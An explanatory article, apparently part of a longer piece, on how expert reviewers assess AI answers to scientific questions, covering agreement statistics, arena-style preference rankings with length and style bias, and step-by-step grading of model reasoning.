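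In the first part, all ten compared the answers with their papers, and most examined numbers, tables and mathematics closely. Some had prepared their own tests, including one who wrote misleading questions to see whether the model would go along with them.

Only one of the ten scientists set out to check the citations. Others came across faulty ones by accident, including one who noticed mistakes in their own name. With the list, eight found invented or incorrect citation details. Rereading the answers is unlikely to explain this increase by itself. In the first part, five scientists had noticed answers that contradicted themselves and four had noticed answers that mixed up their sources, and the scientists found no more of either kind with the list.

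The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that often fabricated references, so its error count is a poor guide to current systems. The scientists' habits are more likely to carry over to them. These habits matter especially when there is no experiment to consult, because a reviewer who relies on published evidence to accept an answer needs that evidence to exist. But checking everything is tiring, as the scientists said of the list of 34 questions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could check citations against digital libraries, which would free experts to look for errors only they can recognise.

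The scientists also wanted different things from an answer. Some asked for full technical detail that others found wordy. Some praised the system for admitting that it could not answer, while others found this frustrating. If they had given each answer an overall score, their scores would have differed even where they saw the same strengths and faults.

### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two reviewers give the same verdict. But if both reviewers pass nearly everything, they will agree on most answers even if neither has read them carefully.

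Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove this effect. Many of them, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

An agreement coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Coefficients differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is for two reviewers, assumes that each passes answers at their actual rate but picks which ones to pass at random.

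Suppose two reviewers grade 100 answers. Both pass 90, both fail 2, and each passes 4 that the other fails. Raw agreement is 92%. Each reviewer passes 94 answers and fails 6, so by chance they would both pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the answers and both fail 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. Expected agreement is therefore 88.72%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

The second column of figures below shows what happens if the reviewers still split on 8 answers but pass only half of the 100.

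| | Nearly all pass | Half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both reviewers fail | 2 | 46 |
| Reviewers split | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected agreement (kappa) | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Statisticians call the low value in the first case the kappa paradox. Kappa can fall to zero even when annotators agree on most items. This happened on some tasks in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, because one of the two annotators had given every item the same label.

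Gwet's AC1, in the last row, calculates expected agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, expected agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of passes. In the first case this is only 11.3%, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes AC1, and its relative AC2 for ordered scales, as more stable than kappa when one verdict is much more common than the other. But *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning by the statisticians Vach and Gerke against treating AC1 as a repaired version of kappa, since it makes a different assumption about chance and therefore measures something else.

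In the example, 0.29 and 0.91 are both correct, and which of them matters depends on what the verdicts are for. The reviewers largely agree about which answers are acceptable but hardly agree about which are bad, since at least one of them failed 10 answers and both failed only 2 of those. If a laboratory wants the review to weed out bad proposals before anyone spends money on them, the low kappa is a good reason for caution. The counts are more informative than any single coefficient, because kappa depends heavily on those 2 answers. Had both reviewers passed them, kappa would be slightly below zero, although raw agreement would still be 92%.

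The same caution applies to ChemExplain. After answering each question, the eight chemists read the evidence from the source paper and rated the question's quality from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues report an average AC2 of 0.913, and chose this coefficient because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, with a mean of 4.53. This value mainly shows that the chemists agreed the questions were good. The chemists also rated 60 questions that a language model had rejected, without knowing about the rejections. They gave these an average of only 3.68, which is more useful evidence that they could recognise weak questions.

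### A consensus of 92% and an alpha of 0.34

Real studies can produce gaps as wide as the one in the example. The 24 papers in the microbial oncogenesis study concern a virus that may cause breast cancer. For each paper, three experts answered 14 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the sample was large enough and whether the findings met a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer. They reached what the study calls consensus on 310 of 336 items, or 92.26%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for any number of reviewers, was only 0.34.

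Part of the gap arises because "consensus" here means that at least two of the three experts gave the same answer, which can easily happen by chance. If a question has only two options, at least two of three people must agree. With three equally popular options, three people choosing at random would reach consensus 78% of the time, and with four, 62.5% of the time. Alpha, by contrast, counts every dissenting answer. If most answers also fell into one category, the effect behind the kappa paradox would have lowered alpha further.

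The team explains the low alpha differently. With so few raters for each item, they argue, one differing answer changed alpha greatly and hid the broader pattern, so they replaced it with their own measures. Overall agreement was fairly good, with all three experts agreeing on most items. Even so, the low alpha suggests that one expert's answers would be an unreliable reference for these questions and that the study was right to use three. It also affects how to read the study's main result, that the answers of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts' as well as another expert's would, because that test is easier to pass when the experts differ more among themselves.

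### How much agreement to expect

No level of agreement is right for every task, but peer review offers a point of comparison. Bao and colleagues collected the reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. They paired papers from the same conference and randomly chose a first and a second reviewer for each paper. Averaged over many such choices, the first reviewers' scores put the two papers in the same order as the second reviewers' scores 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

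Agreement of 61% corresponds to a chance-corrected coefficient of only 0.22. Two reviewers would agree this often if each independently preferred the better paper about 73% of the time, since 0.73² + 0.27² is roughly 0.61.

The 61% figure probably understates how well two experts would agree on a direct comparison. The first reviewers of two different papers are usually different people, so one paper can score higher because its reviewer was more generous. Most of the conferences were in computing, and judging a full paper differs from judging a short answer. Bao and colleagues use the 61% as a minimum that an automated judge of scientific ideas should beat. Science already makes important decisions using reviews that agree only modestly, so a human panel that does no better on open-ended questions is not necessarily careless or badly chosen.

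### Settling disagreements

Many studies need one final verdict for each answer. When reviewers disagree, the verdict can come from adjudication, which means that they discuss the answer until they agree or another expert decides. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two annotators judged each item separately and then resolved their differences to produce the final labels. The agreement figures come from the separate judgments. Figures from after the discussion would be uninformative, because agreement is then always 100%.

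A majority vote is quicker and prevents one persuasive person from deciding the outcome, but nobody learns why the minority disagreed. When experts give written answers, a third approach is to combine them. The experts in the microbial oncogenesis study often made different points about a paper without contradicting one another, so the team merged their three responses into one fuller reference answer.

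Whichever method a study uses, the cause of a disagreement matters more than the vote count. Sometimes experts disagree because the question is poorly designed. In the oncogenesis study, some items let experts select several reasons for a judgement, and on most of these no two experts gave matching answers. Some chose "appropriate methodology" where others chose "inappropriate methodology". The models also did badly on these items. The team concluded that the format was confusing for experts and models alike, and excluded the items from the analysis.

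Sometimes a reviewer makes a mistake or lacks the relevant knowledge. Discussion can usually fix this, because someone can point to the overlooked table or the misread figure. Such mistakes also tend to go in different directions, as the wrong answers in ChemExplain did.

When the field itself is divided, the dissenters settle on the same alternative, can all cite evidence for it, and still hold it after hearing the other side. For example, physicists disagree about what causes superconductivity in cuprates, and they will not resolve that by grading a model's answers. If adjudication forces them to a single verdict, the result depends on who was on the panel, and a model that reports the dispute accurately may lose marks for it. Recording the split is more honest, and laboratories can use it to identify a question worth testing by experiment.

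On 36 of ChemExplain's 600 questions, at most four of the eight chemists chose the labelled answer. GPT-5.4 got 15 of these wrong (42%), compared with 125 of the other 564 (22%). These questions may just be harder, but some may have a second defensible answer.

Graders can sometimes agree about the evidence in a divided field, as they did in the cuprate study. Scientists have not settled whether the virus in the oncogenesis study causes breast cancer, but the items were about what each paper showed, and the three experts directly contradicted one another on only 4 of the 336.

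## Asking experts which answer they prefer

In a preference comparison, two or more systems answer the same question, and a reviewer picks the best answer without knowing which system wrote it. The organisers shuffle the answers, since reviewers may favour whichever one they read first. Reviewers can usually declare a tie, and some studies also let them mark both answers as bad.

### Why comparing is easier than scoring

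In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave numerical answers, such as the share of a box that a circle filled. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The team then turned each person's numbers into comparisons, so that it could mark both groups in the same way. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

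| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was faster than scoring and had a lower error rate in all seven experiments. Two of the tasks had no right answer, so for those the team counted disagreements between workers as errors. People apparently do not compare two things by first scoring each one. Differences in how strictly reviewers mark also affect comparisons less, because a harsh marker and a generous one can still choose the same answer. The cuprate study had to discard grades because of such differences.

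But each comparison provides less information, because a choice between two answers does not record how much better the winner is or whether it is any good. If two models had both recommended MELK as a cancer drug target in 2016, the clearer answer would probably have won, even though both were wrong. Reviewers can mark both answers as bad, but only if they notice the problem.

### SciArena

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers asked questions about the scientific literature and voted on the answers. One question was about the difficulties of characterising large RNA molecules for use in treatments.

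For each question, software searched an index of scientific papers and selected 30 relevant excerpts. Two randomly chosen models received the same excerpts, and each wrote an answer with citations. The models had instructions to use plain text, and another language model then removed any remaining formatting and put the citations into a common style. The researcher saw the models' names only after voting.

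Because both models worked from the same excerpts, a vote mostly reflects how well each one selected, explained and organised the material. It is weak evidence of how well a commercial product finds papers on its own.

By 11 January 2026 the site had 47 models and 20,832 votes.

| Vote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9,107 | 43.7% |
| Answer B | 9,392 | 45.1% |
| Tie | 1,746 | 8.4% |
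| Both bad | 587 | 2.8% |

More than half of these votes came from the first phase, in which 102 researchers cast 13,204 votes, or about 130 each. All were PhD or other graduate students who had published at least two peer-reviewed papers, so they knew their fields but were not senior specialists. Each had also attended an hour of training. The site later accepted votes from the public and used a statistical check to exclude users whose voting looked abnormal.

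A second researcher with a similar background judged 400 of the pairs, 100 from each of four broad disciplines. The two researchers agreed on 82% of them, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts some disagreements as worse than others. Agreement ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When researchers judged their own pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

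A separate review of 133 votes from the wider community found 12 of them (9.0%) wrong. With so few votes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. No experiment had tested the answers, so "wrong" can only mean that another reader of the same answers would reject the vote.

### Why agreement can be much lower

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found much less agreement. They hired five experts to rank long reports on computer science questions. Two experts ranked each set of three reports, and they agreed on only 55.0% of the pairs of reports. Reading and ranking one set took 45 to 50 minutes, so comparison saves little time when the answers are long.

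Part of the difference may come from how studies count ties. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit. But half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from a more generous rule than the one they describe.

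The choice of systems also affects agreement. Several of the six systems in the study were about equally good, and agreement was considerably higher when Hwang and colleagues looked only at three that clearly differed in quality. SciArena drew its pairs at random from models of very different strength, so many of its comparisons were probably easy.

The experts also valued different things. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of how relevant and complete the reports were, while another put much more weight on whether the citations supported the claims. An expert's preference does not show which of these qualities decided it. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using preferences to rank whole systems across many questions, and asking experts about each quality separately for anything more detailed.

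### From votes to a ranking

Forty-seven models can form 1,081 different pairs, so SciArena has only about 19 votes per pair. To rank all the models together, Zhao and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a single strength score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one system beats the other:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ) / 400))

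*R* is the system's score on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Systems with equal scores each win half the time, and a system that is 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Two systems that were never compared directly can still be ranked, because both were compared with some of the same other systems.

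The leader in January 2026 was o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with a score of 1151.4. A close rival scored 1126.4. With a 25-point lead, o3's predicted win rate against that rival is 1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)), or about 54%.

The paper's appendix gives a scale of 400 for a related method that updates scores after every vote, and the leaderboard seems to use the same scale. In the June 2025 results, o3 had 1172.5 points and Claude 4 Opus had 1080.5, which predicts a 63% win rate for o3. In direct comparisons, o3 won 59.1% and lost 27.3%. Splitting the remainder equally between the two models gives o3 66%, close to the prediction. However, these percentages could come from as few as 22 comparisons.

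Two researchers comparing the same pair of answers usually agreed on which was better, so a win rate of 54% does not mean that voters could hardly tell the answers apart. An even split between two models mostly means that each wrote the better answer to about half of the questions. Someone with a single question to ask therefore learns little from a 25-point lead.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the predictions. A high score shows that a model beat its competitors but not that its answers were good, since a model with poor answers can rank first if the others are worse.

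A single score can also hide differences between subjects. In the June 2025 natural science results, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 1111 and Claude 4 Opus scored 1047, which predicts that DeepSeek's model would win 59% of their comparisons. In healthcare, Claude 4 Opus led 1123 to 1041 and would win 62%. Some of this reversal may be chance, because each discipline has only a fraction of the votes.

### Length, citations and formatting

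People can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, tries to measure such influences and adjust its ranking for them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

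log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ + *γz*

Here *β* is a system's strength on a scale where one unit equals about 174 Elo points. The new term contains *z*, the difference between the two answers in some feature such as length, and *γ*, a coefficient for how strongly votes follow that feature. The software estimates *γ* and the strengths together from the votes. To adjust for several features, it adds a term for each.

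LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, measures the difference in length between two answers relative to their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The group then normalises the result so that it can compare coefficients for different features.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to 12,652 public votes on chatbots with web search. The three sites can be compared directly on length, and two on citations.

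| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.334 | 0.249 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 | – |
| Supporting citations | 0.155 | 0.29 | – |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) | 0.27 | – |
| Lists | – | – | 0.031 |
| Headers | – | – | 0.024 |
| Bold text | – | – | 0.019 |

If "normalise" means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a typical advantage in length corresponds to about 24 Elo points on SciArena, 43 on Chatbot Arena and 58 on Search Arena. Even the SciArena figure is about as large as o3's lead over its close rival.

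Zhao and colleagues interpret their lower length coefficient as a sign that SciArena's votes are more reliable. They may be right, but SciArena's answers may also have varied less in length, since both models did the same kind of task with the same excerpts. Each coefficient is relative to the variation in its own data, so smaller differences in length would lower it even if researchers liked long answers as much as anyone else.

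The citation results are better evidence that researchers vote differently from the public. On Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer win votes almost as much as supporting ones did, and contradicting citations had no clear effect. On SciArena, supporting citations helped, while irrelevant or contradicting ones made an answer less likely to win. The comparison is not exact, because language models classified the citations on both sites, and SciArena put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category.

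Some SciArena voters also explained their choices in writing. When the site closed in July 2026, its operator added a summary of 985 explanations to Ai2's *SciArena* (2025). Voters mentioned citation quality in 23.4% of them, completeness and depth in 19.1%, directly answering the question in 16.3%, and factual accuracy in only 5.0%. Perhaps factual errors were rare or voters seldom looked for them.

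An example from the SciArena team suggests how an error could escape notice. The team reviewed 200 votes involving o3 and credited it with explaining the papers it cited in more detail. In the example, o3 and Claude 4 Opus both cite a study of how many meanings children's words have, but Claude 4 Opus puts a turning point at about 31 months of age and o3 puts it near 32. In its published analysis, the team praises o3's extra detail about the method and does not mention the different ages. Both may be rounded versions of the same figure, but a reader would have to open the cited study to find out.

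### What adjustment cannot remove

Adjusting for the length and formatting of answers can change a ranking considerably. When LMSYS did this, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The adjusted ranking could still be wrong, because adjusting for length may remove part of a real advantage. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful material. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which makes it both longer and better. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether voters preferred the length itself or the extra content. An experiment could test this by showing reviewers the same content at different lengths, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

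The coefficients also depend on which features the model includes. On Chatbot Arena, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the model included only formatting and 0.031 when it also included length. Long answers tend to have more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer answers. Other influences, such as a confident tone or technical vocabulary, remain in the scores unless someone measures them. The site, now called Arena, later adjusted for sentiment as well, but warned that unmeasured influences may remain.

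A single length coefficient also averages over all questions. On Search Arena, the coefficient for simple factual questions was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. Adjusting by the overall figure would penalise long answers too heavily on these questions and too lightly on some others.

Adjusting for style cannot correct a mistaken belief that the voters share, such as the old belief that tumour cells depend on MELK. Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer in their own data as the one that suited the user, not necessarily the correct one.

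### Ideation Arena

Asking experts which answer they prefer is most attractive when there is no reference answer, as with proposals for new research. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of such proposals from 105 computer science researchers, who ranged from PhD students to faculty and industry scientists.

The team started with 2,191 published papers and gave each system the titles and abstracts of the works that a paper cited, but not the paper itself. The system had to find a gap in this earlier research and propose a method to fill it. Researchers then compared two proposals on the same topic, in random order and without knowing which systems had written them. The team matched topics to the expertise that the researchers reported. For each of five criteria, the researchers could choose either proposal, a tie or "both bad":

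- overall quality, meaning which idea the researcher would rather invest time and resources in
- novelty, meaning a distinctive and substantial method and not a combination of buzzwords
- feasibility, meaning a realistic experiment with available data and hardware
- significance, meaning the importance of the problem
- specificity, meaning concrete technical detail

Researchers were instructed to judge novelty from the supplied literature and their own knowledge, without looking anything up. They could therefore judge an already published idea to be new if they did not know of it.

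The study ranked 14 language models used on their own and 10 agents, which take a language model through several steps such as proposing, criticising and revising. The table shows a selection of these 24 systems.

| Rank | System | Overall quality (Elo) | Tokens per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 1293.8 | 23,377 |
| 2 | AI-Researcher (agent using DeepSeek V3.2) | 1276.5 | 99,068 |
| 3 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 1221.2 | 16,737 |
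| 4 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1220.7 | 17,184 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1099.5 | 14,860 |
| 17 | ResearchAgent (agent using DeepSeek V3.2) | 910.6 | 119,009 |
| 21 | GPT-4o | 829.9 | 13,980 |
| 24 | MOOSE-Chem (agent using GPT-4o) | 675.2 | 77,227 |

DeepSeek V3.2 gained 177 points as part of the AI-Researcher agent, enough to win about 73% of comparisons with the same model on its own. The other four agents that used DeepSeek V3.2 all scored lower than the model alone. The team had switched off the agents' literature searches and other outside tools, so these results are not a fair test of the original agents. MOOSE-Chem, for example, ran without the chemistry literature it was designed to use and was applied to computer science.

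Individual researchers often disagreed. On the 3,888 pairs that at least two researchers judged, they agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time and about feasibility 53.8% of the time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for overall quality, which is hard to reconcile with 56.8% agreement because the usual formula for chance-corrected agreement would give roughly 0.1 to 0.3, depending on how ties count.

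The ranking was nevertheless stable. The team recalculated it many times, each time with a random half of the researchers, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order. Combining thousands of votes evens out differences between individual judges but does not remove a bias that most of them share.

Experts may be biased toward longer answers. When two systems had similar overall scores, researchers preferred the longer proposal for overall quality in 55.8% of comparisons. Across the five criteria, the figure ranged from 52.8% for novelty to 58.7% for specificity. This test probably understates the effect, because if longer proposals raise a system's score, comparing systems with similar scores cancels part of the advantage.

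The team also adjusted the ranking for length, using an extra term like the one in Chatbot Arena's model. The adjusted ranking had a correlation with the original of 0.84 for overall quality and 0.75 for specificity. The ranking therefore depends much more on how the analysis treats length than on which researchers did the judging. Specificity changed most, as expected, since concrete detail takes space. Here too, the adjustment may remove real merit along with any bias.

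The proposals show why the two are hard to separate. Strong systems wrote full plans with equations, algorithms and experiments. One GPT-5.1 proposal, for teaching a language model new facts without making it forget old ones, listed the training objectives, the methods to compare against and the measures of success. Weak systems often wrote something closer to an abstract. A detailed plan is easier to assess and carry out, but nobody carried out these plans to see whether they worked.

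The five criteria were also less independent than they seem, since systems that scored well on one scored well on the others, with correlations above 0.95. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a general reasoning ability in the models. It could equally come from the judges, if a good overall impression of a proposal raised its marks on every criterion.

The main ranking counts "both bad" as a draw, which hides the fact that the voter found neither proposal acceptable. The team also tried adding an imaginary proposal of acceptable quality and counting each "both bad" vote as a loss to it for both real proposals. The order hardly changed, because such votes were rare. They made up an average of 0.4% of the comparisons involving the top six systems and 4.5% of those involving the bottom six. Researchers could still find a proposal acceptable without expecting it to succeed.

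In pilot studies in biology and physics, four experts per field compared answers from four of the systems. GPT-5.1 came first and GPT-4o last in both fields. Each expert made only about 50 comparisons, and in biology the uncertainty ranges of the top two systems overlapped widely.

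## Reviewing the reasoning step by step

An expert may prefer one answer to another but believe only part of it, and a vote does not record which part. In a step-by-step review, experts divide the answer into steps or claims, label each one, and only then judge the answer as a whole.

### Dividing and labelling an answer

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, had engineers review models' solutions to exam-style problems. The engineers gave each step one of four labels:

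- correct
- correct by another route, for a valid step that differs from the reference solution
- incorrect, along with the type of error
- not a claim, for text that asserts nothing a reviewer could check

The last label keeps steps that only restate the question from raising an answer's score. Suppose an answer has 12 steps, of which 6 only restate the question and 2 are wrong. Ten of the 12 steps (83%) contain no error, but only 4 of the 6 steps that make a claim (67%) are correct.

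The label for another route matters when reviewers have a reference solution. One problem is to calculate a fluid's vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at a certain point from a description of the fluid's motion. The reference solution calculates two rates of change at that point and then combines them. A model combined the formulas for the two rates first, so it needed only one calculation to reach the correct value of 3.9. Software that checked for the reference solution's three quantities gave the model credit for only one, although the argument had no gap.

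Someone also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems from 15 language models. Some solutions were written in short fragments, others in long paragraphs that combined several inferences. The team had another model insert line breaks without changing the words, and the final set averages 13.7 steps per solution. The size of a step affects the results. A paragraph with five claims, one of them false, is entirely incorrect if it counts as one step but 80% correct if each claim counts separately. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if both divided the answers similarly.

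The LSR-Ben annotators also recorded the type of the first error in each flawed solution.

| First error in the solution | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outside knowledge | 19.6% | 13.0% | 43.5% | 27.1% |
| Contradicts facts in the question | 12.3% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 21.1% |
| Miscalculation | 18.4% | 46.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 44.1% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 39.2% |
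| Other | 5.6% | 2.2% | 19.9% | 9.5% |

This mix of errors affects who should review the reasoning. The most common first error in biology was a knowledge error, which only someone who knows the subject will notice, while in chemistry it was a miscalculation, which software can often catch. But these were exam questions, and the science annotators needed only a bachelor's degree in the subject, so research questions may produce a different mix.

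One mistake can fit several types, as when a wrong formula also produces a wrong number. For a separate sample of 137 wrong answers, Gull and colleagues had three engineers per answer go through six questions in a fixed order and stop at the first "yes". The first question was whether the model had invented a value or equation, and the last was whether it had made an arithmetic error, so the label recorded the most basic fault. Chance-corrected agreement between the engineers was very high, at 0.91.

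None of these four labels suits a claim that nobody can check yet, such as GPT-5 Pro's proposal about IL-2, so a reviewer would have to guess. Reviews of open questions therefore need a fifth label for untested claims, or the verdicts will mix what reviewers know with what they predict.

### When a later step builds on a mistake

Suppose a model calculates that a reaction yields 0.20 moles of a product, when the right figure is 0.25. It then correctly multiplies its figure by the product's molar mass, 40 grams per mole, and gets 8 grams instead of 10.

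Sun and colleagues' annotators looked only for the first wrong step in each solution and left everything after it unlabelled, because it is hard to say definitively whether a step that uses an earlier false conclusion is itself flawed. Three annotators examined each solution and gave reasons for their verdicts. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their minds or argue back, for up to two rounds. The team discarded solutions on which all three still differed. These and some other exclusions removed about 15% of the solutions.

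All three annotators agreed on 76% (biology) to 87% (physics) of the solutions to the remaining science problems. These figures reflect agreement after the discussion and exclude the most contested cases, so they overstate how often three people would agree independently.

Marking only the first error gives a clear verdict but loses information. A solution whose only error is in its second step receives the same label as one that is wrong from the second step onwards.

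Examiners in science olympiads, the international competitions for school students, have long graded the reasoning as well as the final answer. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied this practice to language models in *ScienceArena*, a separate project from the SciArena voting site. Two chemistry olympiad gold medallists graded the chemistry answers together, using the official marking schemes. Under these schemes, a correct set-up can earn marks even if the final value is wrong, and a correct-looking answer may earn few if the derivation does not support it. A later part that builds on an earlier mistake can also earn marks, but only if the answer states a concrete intermediate result.

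In the example above, a grader can see the 0.20, multiply it by 40 and confirm the 8. If the model had written only that "the mass follows from the amount of product", the grader would have no value to carry forward. In their notes, the medallists make a similar distinction in chemistry between plausible prose and a commitment to an exact molecular structure. Because the two medallists agreed on each score together, their work does not show how often two graders working separately would award the same carried-forward marks.

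The choice of rule changes the verdict on the second step completely.

| Rule | "0.20 moles" | "8 grams" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark only the first error | Incorrect | No label |
| Give credit for valid later work | Incorrect | Credit |
| Judge each claim by itself | Incorrect | Incorrect |

With research questions, a false step can even lead to a true conclusion. In 2016, a model could have argued that tumour cells depend on MELK, that the drug OTS167 blocks MELK, and that OTS167 should therefore slow tumour cells. The inference is valid and the drug does slow the cells, but gene-editing experiments later showed that the cells do not depend on MELK, so the drug must work in some other way. Marking the whole answer right or wrong would be misleading. Reviewers who labelled the premise, the inference and the conclusion separately would at least have a record of which one to revise when the gene-editing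 results arrived.

### Fifteen experts and 300 solutions

Gull and colleagues also measured how much experts agree on labels of this kind. They chose 15 problem types, covering three levels of difficulty in each of five branches of engineering, and generated four problems of each type. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the much older Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a solution to each of the 60 problems. Fifteen experts, three per branch, labelled the 300 solutions without knowing which model wrote each one.

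The experts labelled the steps, the final answer and the milestones, and judged whether the reasoning was sound overall. A milestone is an intermediate quantity that the reference solution calculates, such as the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is needed to find its flow rate.

Three more rounds followed. First, the experts wrote a reason for each of the 1,042 "incorrect" labels they had given to steps. Next, each expert labelled seven solutions again without consulting the first set of labels. Finally, the 255 steps on which the experts had disagreed were adjudicated blind.

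| What the experts labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 0.966 |
| Milestones | 0.880 |
| Steps | 0.781 |
| Solutions labelled twice by the same expert | 0.828 |

The top three values are Fleiss' kappa, which extends the correction for chance to more than two reviewers, and the last is Cohen's kappa. The experts agreed most where they had least to interpret. A final answer either matches the right value or does not, whereas a step can be badly worded, or correct but useless.

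Experts agreed with themselves only slightly more than with one another (bottom two rows), so much of the disagreement about steps may come from individual inconsistency rather than real differences of opinion. The comparison is rough because it uses two different coefficients and each expert reviewed only seven solutions twice.

The experts' verdicts on overall soundness added little to what the final answers already showed. If one picked a solution the experts called sound and another they called unsound, the sound one would have the better final answer about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Perhaps bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number on such problems. But the experts may also have been more forgiving of an argument once they could see that its answer was right. If so, reviewers of open questions might read the steps more generously when they already believe the conclusion.

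By labeling each step, experts found 178 incorrect steps in solutions that reached the correct answer. Of these, 175 were calculation slips and only three were more serious. This suggests that models seldom reach the right answer through a wrong principle, but it could also mean that such errors are easy to miss.

The team took 60 correct solutions and misstated a rule in each without changing any numbers. One altered step, for example, defined the hydraulic radius of a channel as the length of its wetted edge divided by its cross-sectional area, which is upside down, but still divided the right numbers in the right order. Four language models acting as judges noticed between 13% and 37% of these changes. The team reports no such test of the human experts, so we can't tell from the study how many they would have caught.

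Humans did very well on a related task. Before using EngTrace's 150 problem types, Gull and colleagues had three experts per branch check them, with 20 deliberately faulty ones hidden among them. Every expert rejected every faulty problem type in their branch, for a total of 60 rejections out of 60. However, these faults all produced wrong numbers, and the experts had to solve a problem of each type by hand before seeing the reference solution.

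An immunologist cannot do the same with the T cell question, because nobody knows the answer. Every problem in EngTrace has an answer and intermediate values that a program can calculate, so its kappas are probably at the upper end of what to expect. The study of a possible link between a virus and breast cancer dealt with something closer to an open question. Its three experts reached a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.34, although on questions about published papers rather than the steps of an argument.

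### Checking claims without the model's evidence

The review of reports by the Kosmos system came closer to the conditions of real research. Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from these reports without seeing the code or paper that each statement cited. The scientists had to analyse the data themselves or search the literature, and they marked a statement "Refuted" if their own work gave a different result.

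Withholding the evidence makes reviewers find independent grounds for a claim, whereas a reviewer who opens the cited paper first may simply agree with it. But two competent analysts can make different choices with the same data, so some of the "Refuted" statements may be defensible. This design also makes faulty citations impossible to find, because a scientist who finds support for a claim in one paper will not notice that Kosmos cited a different paper that doesn't support it. The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study tended to overlook this kind of error.

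The scientists also had only two labels, "Supported" and "Refuted", so one who searched and found no evidence either way had no suitable option. This would happen most often with statements that interpret data and literature together, which are the most likely to be new.

These interpretations may have scored worst (57.9%, against 85.5% for data analysis and 82.1% for literature) partly because they rely on earlier statements that were wrong. If each interpretation needs one statement from the data and one from the literature, and errors in the two are independent, both would be right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). Faulty inputs could then explain more than half of the failures among the interpretations, and poor inference the rest. This is only an illustration, as there were only about 19 interpretations, and the real division is unknown because the scientists judged each statement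 in isolation. A review that followed the links between statements could have separated the two causes.

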